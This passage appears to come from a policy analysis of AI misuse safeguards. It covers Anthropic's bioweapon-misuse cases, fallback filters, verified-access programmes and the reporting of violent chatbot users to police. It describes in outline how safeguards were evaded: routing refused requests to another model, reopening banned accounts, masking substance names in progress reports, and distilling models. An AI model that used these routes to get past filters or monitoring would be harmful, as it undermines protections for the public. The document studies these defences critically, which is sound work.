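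The value of a fallback also depends on how capable the weaker model is. By August, Fable 5 was passing flagged requests to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as able to help people make known weapons. The fallback therefore withholds only the extra ability that Fable 5 has, and the narrow filter has to block any weapons help that Opus 5 could give.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later versions. Fable 5.1, released in September, has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and many flagged biology questions still go to less capable models, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that biomedical organisations can apply for a version with looser filters.

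### Five cases from the company's own records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes five real projects in which scientists worked with an AI model for weeks and which could have supported the development of biological weapons. Test questions can't show this kind of extended use. The company wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, described the people involved as working scientists, and said it was not asserting that they intended harm.

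| Project | What worried Anthropic | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute | Blocked the requests, though Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research |
| Planning and analysis for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | The results could help someone create a dangerous strain, or cause an accident | Kept the work off the stronger models, while weaker ones helped for several weeks |
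| A grant application about how certain viruses resist the body's defences | The findings could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen one | Let it through, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Software for designing medicines from natural toxins | The same software could design harmful compounds | Let most of it through |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The researcher told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports | Let most of it through |

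None of these projects used Fable 5, so they test the older, narrower filters. In three of the five cases, Anthropic's filter let the work through, although several news reports, including McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, said that Anthropic had blocked the work. Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

Anthropic concludes that its filters work well on the subjects they cover, and cites the first two projects in the table. The military case is weak evidence, because Anthropic discovered it when the filter blocked a request. If the filter had missed a similar request from somebody else, Anthropic might never have investigated that person. The pandemic case is better evidence. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on the weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that these provided limited help, mostly clerical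 support with data analysis and study design.

The military case also shows how little a block may achieve. The scientists had reached Claude through an intermediary that served dozens of researchers and sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

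The toxin projects got through because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds. Fable 5's broader filter, which restricts toxicology and molecular design, would probably have diverted both projects to Opus 5. But Opus 5 drafted the virus grant application, so a diverted scientist might still have received a lot of help.

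Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It said that most were ordinary civilian science and that some had notable dual-use potential, but it did not say how many did. McPhillips overstates this finding by describing all the efforts as potentially concerning.

None of the scientists in the five cases was shown to want mass death, and even a secret weapons programme would normally serve a government that wants its own population to survive. The cases therefore test how well a company can read intent, but they don't help estimate how many users want everyone dead. The 30-day search doesn't either, because its 35 projects weren't a random sample of users. Even if they had been, and Anthropic had established that none of the people behind them wanted everyone dead, the true share could still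 be as high as 8%, by the same formula that gave an upper limit for a filter's refusal rate. Bostrom's guess for the share of people willing to help destroy civilisation is closer to one in a million.

### Could Anthropic tell what the scientists wanted?

Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that a classifier therefore can't allow the benefits while preventing the harm. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, a plan it had announced in June.

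The cases support the first part of this conclusion fairly well. Anthropic's investigators had much more to go on than a classifier does, including account histories, institutional links and, in one case, thousands of messages, but they still couldn't say whether the research had a hostile purpose. This is evidence that a company's records are not enough to decide some cases. Because Anthropic selected these cases as notable examples, and nobody outside the research programmes knows the truth about them, they can't establish how often investigators would guess right.

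A scientist may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of those researchers had used an AI model, even perfect knowledge of their intentions would have revealed nothing harmful. Anthropic would have needed to know what the institute's leaders intended.

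Intent was easier to judge in another case in the same report. A group in northern Yemen hid the purpose of the software it was writing with Claude, which was to guide rockets. The group test-fired one and came back within hours to ask why it had failed. Rocket guidance software has far fewer innocent uses than knowledge of how a virus resists the immune system. Intent was harder to judge in the biology cases at least partly because of the subject, and a better classifier might not remove that difficulty.

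### The dispute over the cases

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the research was not suspicious in itself. The pathogens already make people ill in various parts of the world, so scientists have good reason to study them. A military institute may have good reason too; the United States military, for example, funds research on diseases that threaten its troops. Koblentz said that nobody could determine from the published cases whether or how the research was related to a weapons programme. He would want to know about the scientists' earlier publications, their institution, their funding and any other evidence that their country had such a programme.

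The scientists had also evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. Koblentz accepts that this could point to a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it could also mean that they wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

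This objection is strong because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the regions concerned, so anyone who used it there had evaded the restrictions, whether they were working on a vaccine or a weapon. Among those users, evasion has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't change the odds that someone is dangerous. Anthropic also mentions that one group cited articles about the dual-use nature of its field, but a conscientious scientist would do that too. The request for vague progress reports is better evidence of concealment, since nobody needed vague reports to get access to Claude, though a researcher might also want them to protect unpublished work from rivals.

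In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes two other experts who had read the report before its release and were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to build dangerous pathogens. Both went further than Anthropic, which said it didn't know the purpose of the research.

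Weber's remedy doesn't depend on who is right about the five cases. He wants to limit the most capable models to trusted researchers and deny them to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, those countries are still developing biological weapons. This policy uses country and institution as a proxy for intent. It could slow a weapons programme, but it would shut out every honest virologist in those countries and still give access to a trusted researcher in an approved country who privately wanted everyone dead.

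Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and disclosing them, but complained that all of this was voluntary. No US policy requires companies to assess their models for biological risks that threaten national security. Representative Greg Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, similarly objected to relying on AI companies' goodwill. The evidence also comes only from Anthropic, so outsiders can't check whether it chose representative cases or interpreted them fairly.

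### Does open malice mark an amateur?

Anthropic argues that an openly stated wish to do harm is often evidence that a user isn't very sophisticated, because capable attackers disguise their work as ordinary research. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that he doesn't see people announce, "Hey, I want to build a biological weapon to kill everybody."

The reasoning is plausible, and it fits the contrast between R.I.S.E., whose founders confided in new recruits, and the more secretive Aum Shinrikyo. But the five cases add little support, because Anthropic chose them as examples of work that looked plausibly beneficial. That choice would have excluded openly malicious users.

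The claim is also easy to reverse by mistake. Suppose 100 people want to carry out a biological attack, and ten of them are skilled. One of the skilled people and 30 of the unskilled ones tell an AI model what they want to do.

| | State their aim | Keep quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Unskilled | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Of the 31 who state their aim, 30 are unskilled, as Anthropic would expect. But 60 of the 69 who do not are also unskilled, so silence is poor evidence of skill. A company that acted only on open statements would miss 69 of the 100 attackers, including nine of the ten skilled ones.

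Someone who is bad at hiding their plans may still be good at biology. A trained scientist in a personal crisis might stop caring who knew, particularly if they expected to die. Many of the school attackers, mass shooters and lone terrorists in the studies of leakage revealed their intentions beforehand and still went on to attack. Those attacks required much less expertise than a biological weapon, but they are a reason not to assume that anyone who makes an open threat is a harmless amateur.

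Low sophistication is also less reassuring when the person has a capable AI model. Amodei worries about people who have the motive but lack the ability, and by Anthropic's reasoning they are also the most likely to say what they want. An openly murderous request for biological help is therefore worth stopping even if the person asking could do nothing alone. Refusing it inconveniences an honest user little, because someone with a legitimate purpose can usually ask again without the threat.

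## Verified access: checking who the user is

A company has reason to refuse a request that contains a threat, but most requests for biological help contain none, and Anthropic concluded from its five cases that a classifier can't sort those by intent. Under verified access, the company checks who the user is, where they work and who is responsible for them, all of which are easier to check than intent, and users who aren't verified keep the filtered model.

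Verified access works mainly by reducing the number of people who can use a capability. Suppose a company opens one to 100,000 verified scientists instead of a billion users, and one person in a million in either group wants mass death. The expected number of people with access who want mass death falls from 1,000 to 0.1, even though the company hasn't learned what any of them intends. But a scientist can do more with the capability than a layperson, so the benefit depends on how much more.

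| A dangerous scientist's chance of success, compared with a dangerous layperson's | Share of the total risk removed |
|---|---|
| The same | 99.99% |
| 1,000 times as high | 91% |
| 100,000 times as high | 9% |

The top rows probably fit smaller attacks, which a layperson with good instructions might manage. The bottom row may be more accurate for an attempt to kill everyone, if only an expert has any chance of succeeding.

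### What the programmes check

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which passes research biology requests to an Opus model. Mythos handles those requests itself for customers admitted to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. When Anthropic released the two models in September 2026, it had enrolled the program's first participants but did not say how many, and only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

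By November, life scientists could apply to use a newer version of Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters, which may matter almost as much as access to Mythos itself. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein design test, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. At least for this kind of work, a verified scientist gains more from the looser filter than from the stronger model.

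Verified users are still monitored. Anthropic says all its other safeguards stay in place, and by default it keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is also introducing a system that stores this data in the customer's cloud account. Automated checks still run there, but by default the customer does any human review. A company's own biologists may understand a suspicious request better than Anthropic's staff would, but they would be judging their colleagues.

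OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits applications to organisations. They have to provide a verifiable identity and affiliation, show that the person applying has authority to do so, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. Approved work includes vaccine development, public health, data analysis and supervised scientific education. This route gives access to OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations that want its most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

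The form also addresses misuse by members of an approved organisation. The customer warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI about misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The value of these promises depends on whether anybody checks them. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and the terms give the customer no right of appeal.

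Google DeepMind has restricted access to AlphaFold 3, a more specialised system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It published the code in November 2024, but researchers have to apply for the trained parameters and may use them only for non-commercial work. The non-commercial rule excludes even a drug company with excellent safety practices, so it seems to protect Google's business at least as much as the public. Approved researchers run the model on their own machines, so Google can't monitor their use of it the way Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor use of their own models.

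Verified access is further along in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos, and the company has announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, all of which include the company's most capable models. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. A similar scheme in biology could give a small laboratory some extra help without giving it everything that a vaccine developer needs.

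### Would the checks have stopped earlier attackers?

Aum Shinrikyo would probably have failed OpenAI's test at the check on the institution, because virology doesn't fit the mission of a religious sect that started as a yoga studio. Checking only the scientists would not have been enough. The sect's biologists had real qualifications, and a criminal record check in 1990 would have missed the murders that some members had committed, because the police had not solved them.

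The same rule would have helped Steven Pera of R.I.S.E. get access, because he was a biology student at a real college and OpenAI's approved uses include supervised education. Stopping him would then have depended on his supervisor. A hospital had already caught Pera growing unauthorised cultures and made him leave, apparently without warning the college. Under OpenAI's terms, a hospital that found him misusing the programme would have had to report him within a day, and OpenAI could then have warned the college or cut off his access there. A background check might have shown Allen Schwander's recent arrests, but OpenAI asks for background checks only "where appropriate".

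No published account links Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, to a research institution, so he could not have joined either programme. Being excluded would not have hindered his attack, which used an ordinary bomb.

Verification would therefore have worked best against outsiders who couldn't plausibly claim to belong to an institution. Pera is more worrying because he already had a place in a laboratory. A professional scientist would have been even harder to exclude.

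### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI came to suspect a government scientist and for several years concentrated on the wrong one, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Officials publicly called him a "person of interest", and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

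By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same laboratory who worked on anthrax vaccines and had helped the FBI examine one of the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department and the FBI closed it in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories and found that eight shared four unusual mutations with the spores in the letters. They traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. But more than 100 people could have had access to that material, so the FBI needed other evidence to single him out. It pointed, for example, to the evenings he had spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted.

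In 2011 the National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but less conclusive than the Justice Department had suggested. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The council did not examine the rest of the investigation or say whether Ivins was guilty.

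If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker would have passed every check on OpenAI's form, because Ivins had a verifiable identity, a government employer, and a research purpose that matched his laboratory's mission. If the FBI was wrong, the attacker was still probably an insider or someone supplied by one, because only a limited number of laboratories held the strain used in the attacks. So the council's doubts about the flask weaken the evidence against Ivins much more than the evidence that insiders are a risk.

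A panel of behavioural experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. But the panel already knew what he was accused of, and many people with similar records never hurt anybody. An AI company that excluded scientists because of past mental illness would turn away far more harmless people than dangerous ones, and might discourage others from seeking treatment.

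The case is also a poor example of someone wanting to kill everyone. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for his vaccine work, and the letters to news organisations told readers to take penicillin. There is no comparable case of a biologist with legitimate access trying to kill everyone, so the letters show that a trusted scientist could turn to murder, but they can't be used to estimate how often one would want everyone dead.

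Unlike the Army, an AI company can see what a verified scientist asks its model. The record so far is short. Anthropic reported that only one of the misuse cases it described from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos models, and in that case somebody was illicitly copying a model's abilities. That is mildly encouraging, but few people had access to Mythos, and the report covered only a selection of notable cases. Misuse by a real virologist might also look like normal work.

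### Who is left out

Checks on institutions exclude people with no affiliation. An independent researcher can't apply to OpenAI's programme, and a student can benefit only through a college or laboratory that has applied.

Small companies can apply, but the conditions suit large ones. OpenAI suggests separating duties for people with privileged access, which is difficult in a three-person firm. It also requires customers to cover third-party claims against OpenAI that arise from use that breaches the terms. A large drug company can have its lawyers assess that risk, but one successful claim could put a start-up out of business. Meeting these conditions depends more on a firm's size and administration than on whether its founders are dangerous.

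Anthropic's help with costs also favours institutions. Its *Expanding support for scientists* announces a discounted plan for principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, at academic or nonprofit institutions. Once Anthropic has verified them, they can add other researchers in their laboratories. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in free credits per project, but Anthropic considers whether the team is attached to a research institution and screens the proposal for biosecurity risks. Neither scheme gives access to Mythos, and the credit programme explicitly excludes access to nonpublic models.

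Nationality and location can exclude even a scientist with a perfect record. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some regions, and at first it opened Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. American customers also lost access to the earlier Mythos 5 for a time, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A virologist in an unsupported country may be studying a disease that kills people nearby, but can't change the reason they were refused.

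Anthropic replies that these limits are temporary. It says it is working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" and wants a safe, scalable path for researchers. Its August revision of the Fable filter also made verification less necessary for students and patients, but not for independent virologists.

OpenAI defends its checks as a way to distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. Those two groups leave out independent researchers, who may have a legitimate need but no institution overseeing their work. A university or professional society could vouch for them and supervise their access, though it would have to take responsibility for scientists it doesn't employ. A company that rejects an applicant should also give a reason and let someone else review the decision. Otherwise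 an honest scientist with an unusual career can't get a mistaken rejection corrected, and the company is less likely to learn of its error.

### Models that nobody can restrict

Verification works only while the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so people can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't check who they are, read their conversations or take the model back.

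The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. A few months can look like a wide gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, and Fable 5.2, released five months after Fable 5, scored 74.6%. An open model five months behind the best closed one would therefore score about a third as much.

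But the size of the gap matters less than whether the open model is already dangerous. Fable 5, which has the lowest of those scores, is the model that Anthropic thought could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. If an open model matched its biological abilities, anyone could have that help, however far ahead the closed models were. The test can't show when this will happen, because it measures scientific work in general and Anthropic ran it with Fable 5's filters on, which probably lowered the score. Developers of open models could also delay this by leaving the riskiest material out of the training data.

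Developers can shorten the delay through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger closed model. Anthropic calls this a safety risk because the developer can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards, and it has made its newer models harder to distill. Verification may also help a little, since an outsider can't train a model on answers that Mythos gives only to verified scientists.

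Restricting access to a closed model therefore gives governments and laboratories time, perhaps months, to improve vaccines, disease surveillance and other defences. The restrictions should also change as open models improve. Once a good open model can answer a question, a company gains little by withholding the answer from a student or an independent researcher. Someone who wants everyone dead could use the open model, while an honest person who relied on the closed one would still be turned away.

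## Violent conversations and reports to the police

Filters and identity checks limit what a model will do for a user. When a user writes about killing people, the AI company also has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to report one such user, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence, and staff reviewed them. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that cites the Wall Street Journal. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

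Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

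OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the banned account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. For that to happen, the police would have had to take it seriously in June and do something that still made a difference eight months later. The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT, and it separated her later messages from the ones that had alarmed the reviewers.

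### OpenAI's old rule and its new one

OpenAI's earlier policy statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, said the company might tell the police about a user if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI did not report users who were a danger only to themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the June 2025 decision not to report the account to the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She presented OpenAI's flexible criteria as a change. This implies that a missing target, means or time had previously counted against a report, though the letter doesn't say the old rule required all three. Under the newer criteria, OpenAI would report the same account if it were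 discovered today.

That last statement is weak evidence that the new rule works, because hindsight makes her messages, like other attackers' remarks, look more like warnings. A fairer test would be to show reviewers a mix of old accounts, including hers, without telling them who went on to kill, and count how many they would report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a test.

The new rule still requires a risk of imminent violence, but the shooting came eight months after the ban. Either the messages suggested an earlier attack that she didn't carry out, or OpenAI now uses "imminent" loosely.

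O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so at least some of it seems to have happened before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any attempt to apply the criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A search of those accounts might have found the shooter's in time.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. It will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it closes the teenager's account over violence. A parent knows the child and may know whether there is a gun in the house, so a parent who gets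 an alert can put a worrying message in context without involving the police.

### Two reports by Anthropic

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases, in August and September 2026, in which Anthropic reported users to the police. In the August case, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

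The threat was against Anthropic's own staff, so the company had an unusually strong reason to take no chances. Even so, more than three days passed between the message and the call, including a whole weekend in which the man could have acted if he had meant it.

The second case began on 26 September, when a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as summarised in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human review team read and reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She later said she used AI like a "diary".

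She faces a felony charge over a written threat, which carries up to 15 years in prison (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). The court set her arraignment for 2 November, but news outlets don't seem to have reported what happened.

The Florida law covers only threats made in a way that allows another person to view them, as TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explains. A court may therefore have to decide whether a private conversation with a chatbot qualifies. The woman may have assumed that nobody would read her conversation, but Anthropic's staff did.

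Her arrest doesn't show that she would have shot anyone, and a conviction wouldn't either, because the threat itself is a crime. Her messages are consistent with a real plan, but also with a burst of rage that would have passed by morning. Because deputies intervened, nobody can find out which it was. A company that counted every arrest as a prevented attack would overstate how well its monitoring works.

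The two companies' written rules differ more than their handling of these cases might suggest.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it may tell the police | It sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | It believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property |
| Whether the harm must be imminent | Yes | Not under its privacy policy |
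| Who looks at the case | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | A human review team, according to the Florida arrest report |
| What the public knows about the number | More than 200 referrals from July to September 2026 | Two cases in the press |

Anthropic's wording comes from a privacy policy that took effect on 10 September, after the San Francisco case. A separate policy on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case, but objects that its policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

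### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals to police is roughly one for every 5 million weekly ChatGPT users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose which countries were involved, earlier figures for comparison, or how many referrals led to an arrest or charge.

OpenAI says these referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son.

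Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began. He also denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, or that he carried on after ChatGPT had responded to a real plan.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as its violence referrals. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about. A reviewer can also usually recognise such material from the file itself, whereas someone reading a violent message has to guess what its writer will do later.

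The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in those six months, up from 10 in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI disclosed data in only one case. Going by these numbers, OpenAI contacts the police about possible violence much more often than the police contact it in an emergency, so the quality of the warnings depends mostly on the company's judgement.

OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly safety reports in early 2027. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to giving the number of referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful figure would be the share of reported users whom the police investigated and considered dangerous. Police forces would have to send that information back to OpenAI, and banks have had little success getting similar feedback on their suspicious activity reports.

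### The lawsuits

By April, the family of a girl seriously injured in the Tumbler Ridge shooting was suing OpenAI for negligence. Witnesses announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. Eby blamed OpenAI for these lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The British Columbia government then sued as well. Florida has sued separately, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to several harms, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

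*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that a federal court in California is handling 41 lawsuits over the shooting. The plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If the plaintiffs can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have recognised the danger, though it can still argue that other reviewers reasonably disagreed.

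OpenAI first argued that the cases should be heard in British Columbia. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the lawsuits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free speech argument seems to apply mainly to what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar. It is a less obvious defence against the plaintiffs' complaint that the company did not warn the police. News reports up to 5 December mention no ruling on the motion.

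The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on 3 December that the public may read most of the chat logs, and ordered their release on 8 December. The parties still have to agree on how to submit the passages about weapons and explosives under seal. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons to keep the logs secret, but Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for that.

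The logs should help readers judge the June 2025 decision by showing how specific the messages were. But readers won't be able to tell from them whether the reviewers missed an obvious warning or one of thousands that looked much the same.

### What existing laws allow or require

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose their users' messages. An exception allows disclosure, but doesn't require it, when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the Act wouldn't stop an AI company from reporting users whose threats fall short of an emergency.

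Canada's federal privacy law also lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. After the shooting, Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned that they would regulate the company if it didn't change its practices.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, meaning companies that store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place", even if they aren't imminent, so it could require a report in cases where OpenAI's own rule would not. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted information. OpenAI has published transparency reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025,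 which suggests it accepts that the Act covers at least part of its service.

### Whether companies should have to warn

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a therapist's. He relies on a California rule from the 1976 case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

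Stacey says that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That argument may succeed in court, but it doesn't explain why a licence should matter to the person in danger. A company that invites people to confide in its product, and has staff read the most alarming conversations, can learn much the same thing as the therapist did.

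The best argument for a duty to warn is what the company already knows. By the time a dozen employees were discussing one account, OpenAI had much more information than a classifier's flag. A report also does little harm compared with a massacre. In the cost comparison used earlier, a death counted as a loss of $10 million and a police visit to a harmless person as a loss of $10,000. If a report had a one in ten chance of preventing eight deaths, it would be worth $8 million, enough to justify up to 800 false reports for each true one. But if a false report typically led to weeks in jail, at a cost of $100,000, the limit would fall to 80. Whether a company should report somebody therefore depends partly on what the police are likely to do next.

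The argument against a duty to report is that companies are poor judges of danger. OpenAI's employees read the same messages and disagreed. A reviewer reading a stranger's text may not know whether it is a plan, a joke or a draft of a novel, whereas a therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask what they meant. If courts made companies pay for attacks they failed to report but not for false reports, companies would protect themselves by reporting almost anything. OpenAI said after the shooting that it limited its alerts to imminent risks because broader reporting could cause unintended harm.

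A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. A law could require a report only when a company's own reviewers conclude that a threat is credible, so reviewers wouldn't have to predict violence any better than they do now. But lawmakers would have to decide whose conclusion counts, because in the Tumbler Ridge case two reviewers allegedly found the threat credible and their leaders overruled them. Lawmakers would also have to deal with companies that tell reviewers not to write such conclusions down, or that stop reviewing conversations. The *Tarasoff* court partly addressed this problem by holding therapists responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew, but an equivalent rule for AI companies would push them to read more private conversations.

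Another difficulty with Stacey's comparison is that the psychologist in *Tarasoff* had already told the police, but nobody had warned the victim. A company can warn a potential victim only if the user has identified one.

### A wish that everyone die

In the Florida, San Francisco and Brazilian cases, the users allegedly named people or a place that the police could protect. Two of the users also claimed to have a gun. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers apparently had less evidence, because the conversations were about gun violence but contained no plan that the company considered imminent. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to alert the authorities. Somebody who wanted everyone dead could easily give reviewers even less evidence.

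Suppose a user tells a chatbot every night that they want the human race to die. There is no particular person to warn or for the police to protect. California has since limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim, so a patient who hates all of humanity may not trigger the duty that Stacey wants to extend. The user also hasn't threatened to do anything, so the messages probably fall outside Florida's law on written threats and OpenAI's rule on imminent harm. Anthropic's privacy policy is loose enough to allow a report, but it has no criteria for distinguishing this user from all the others who write such things when they are miserable.

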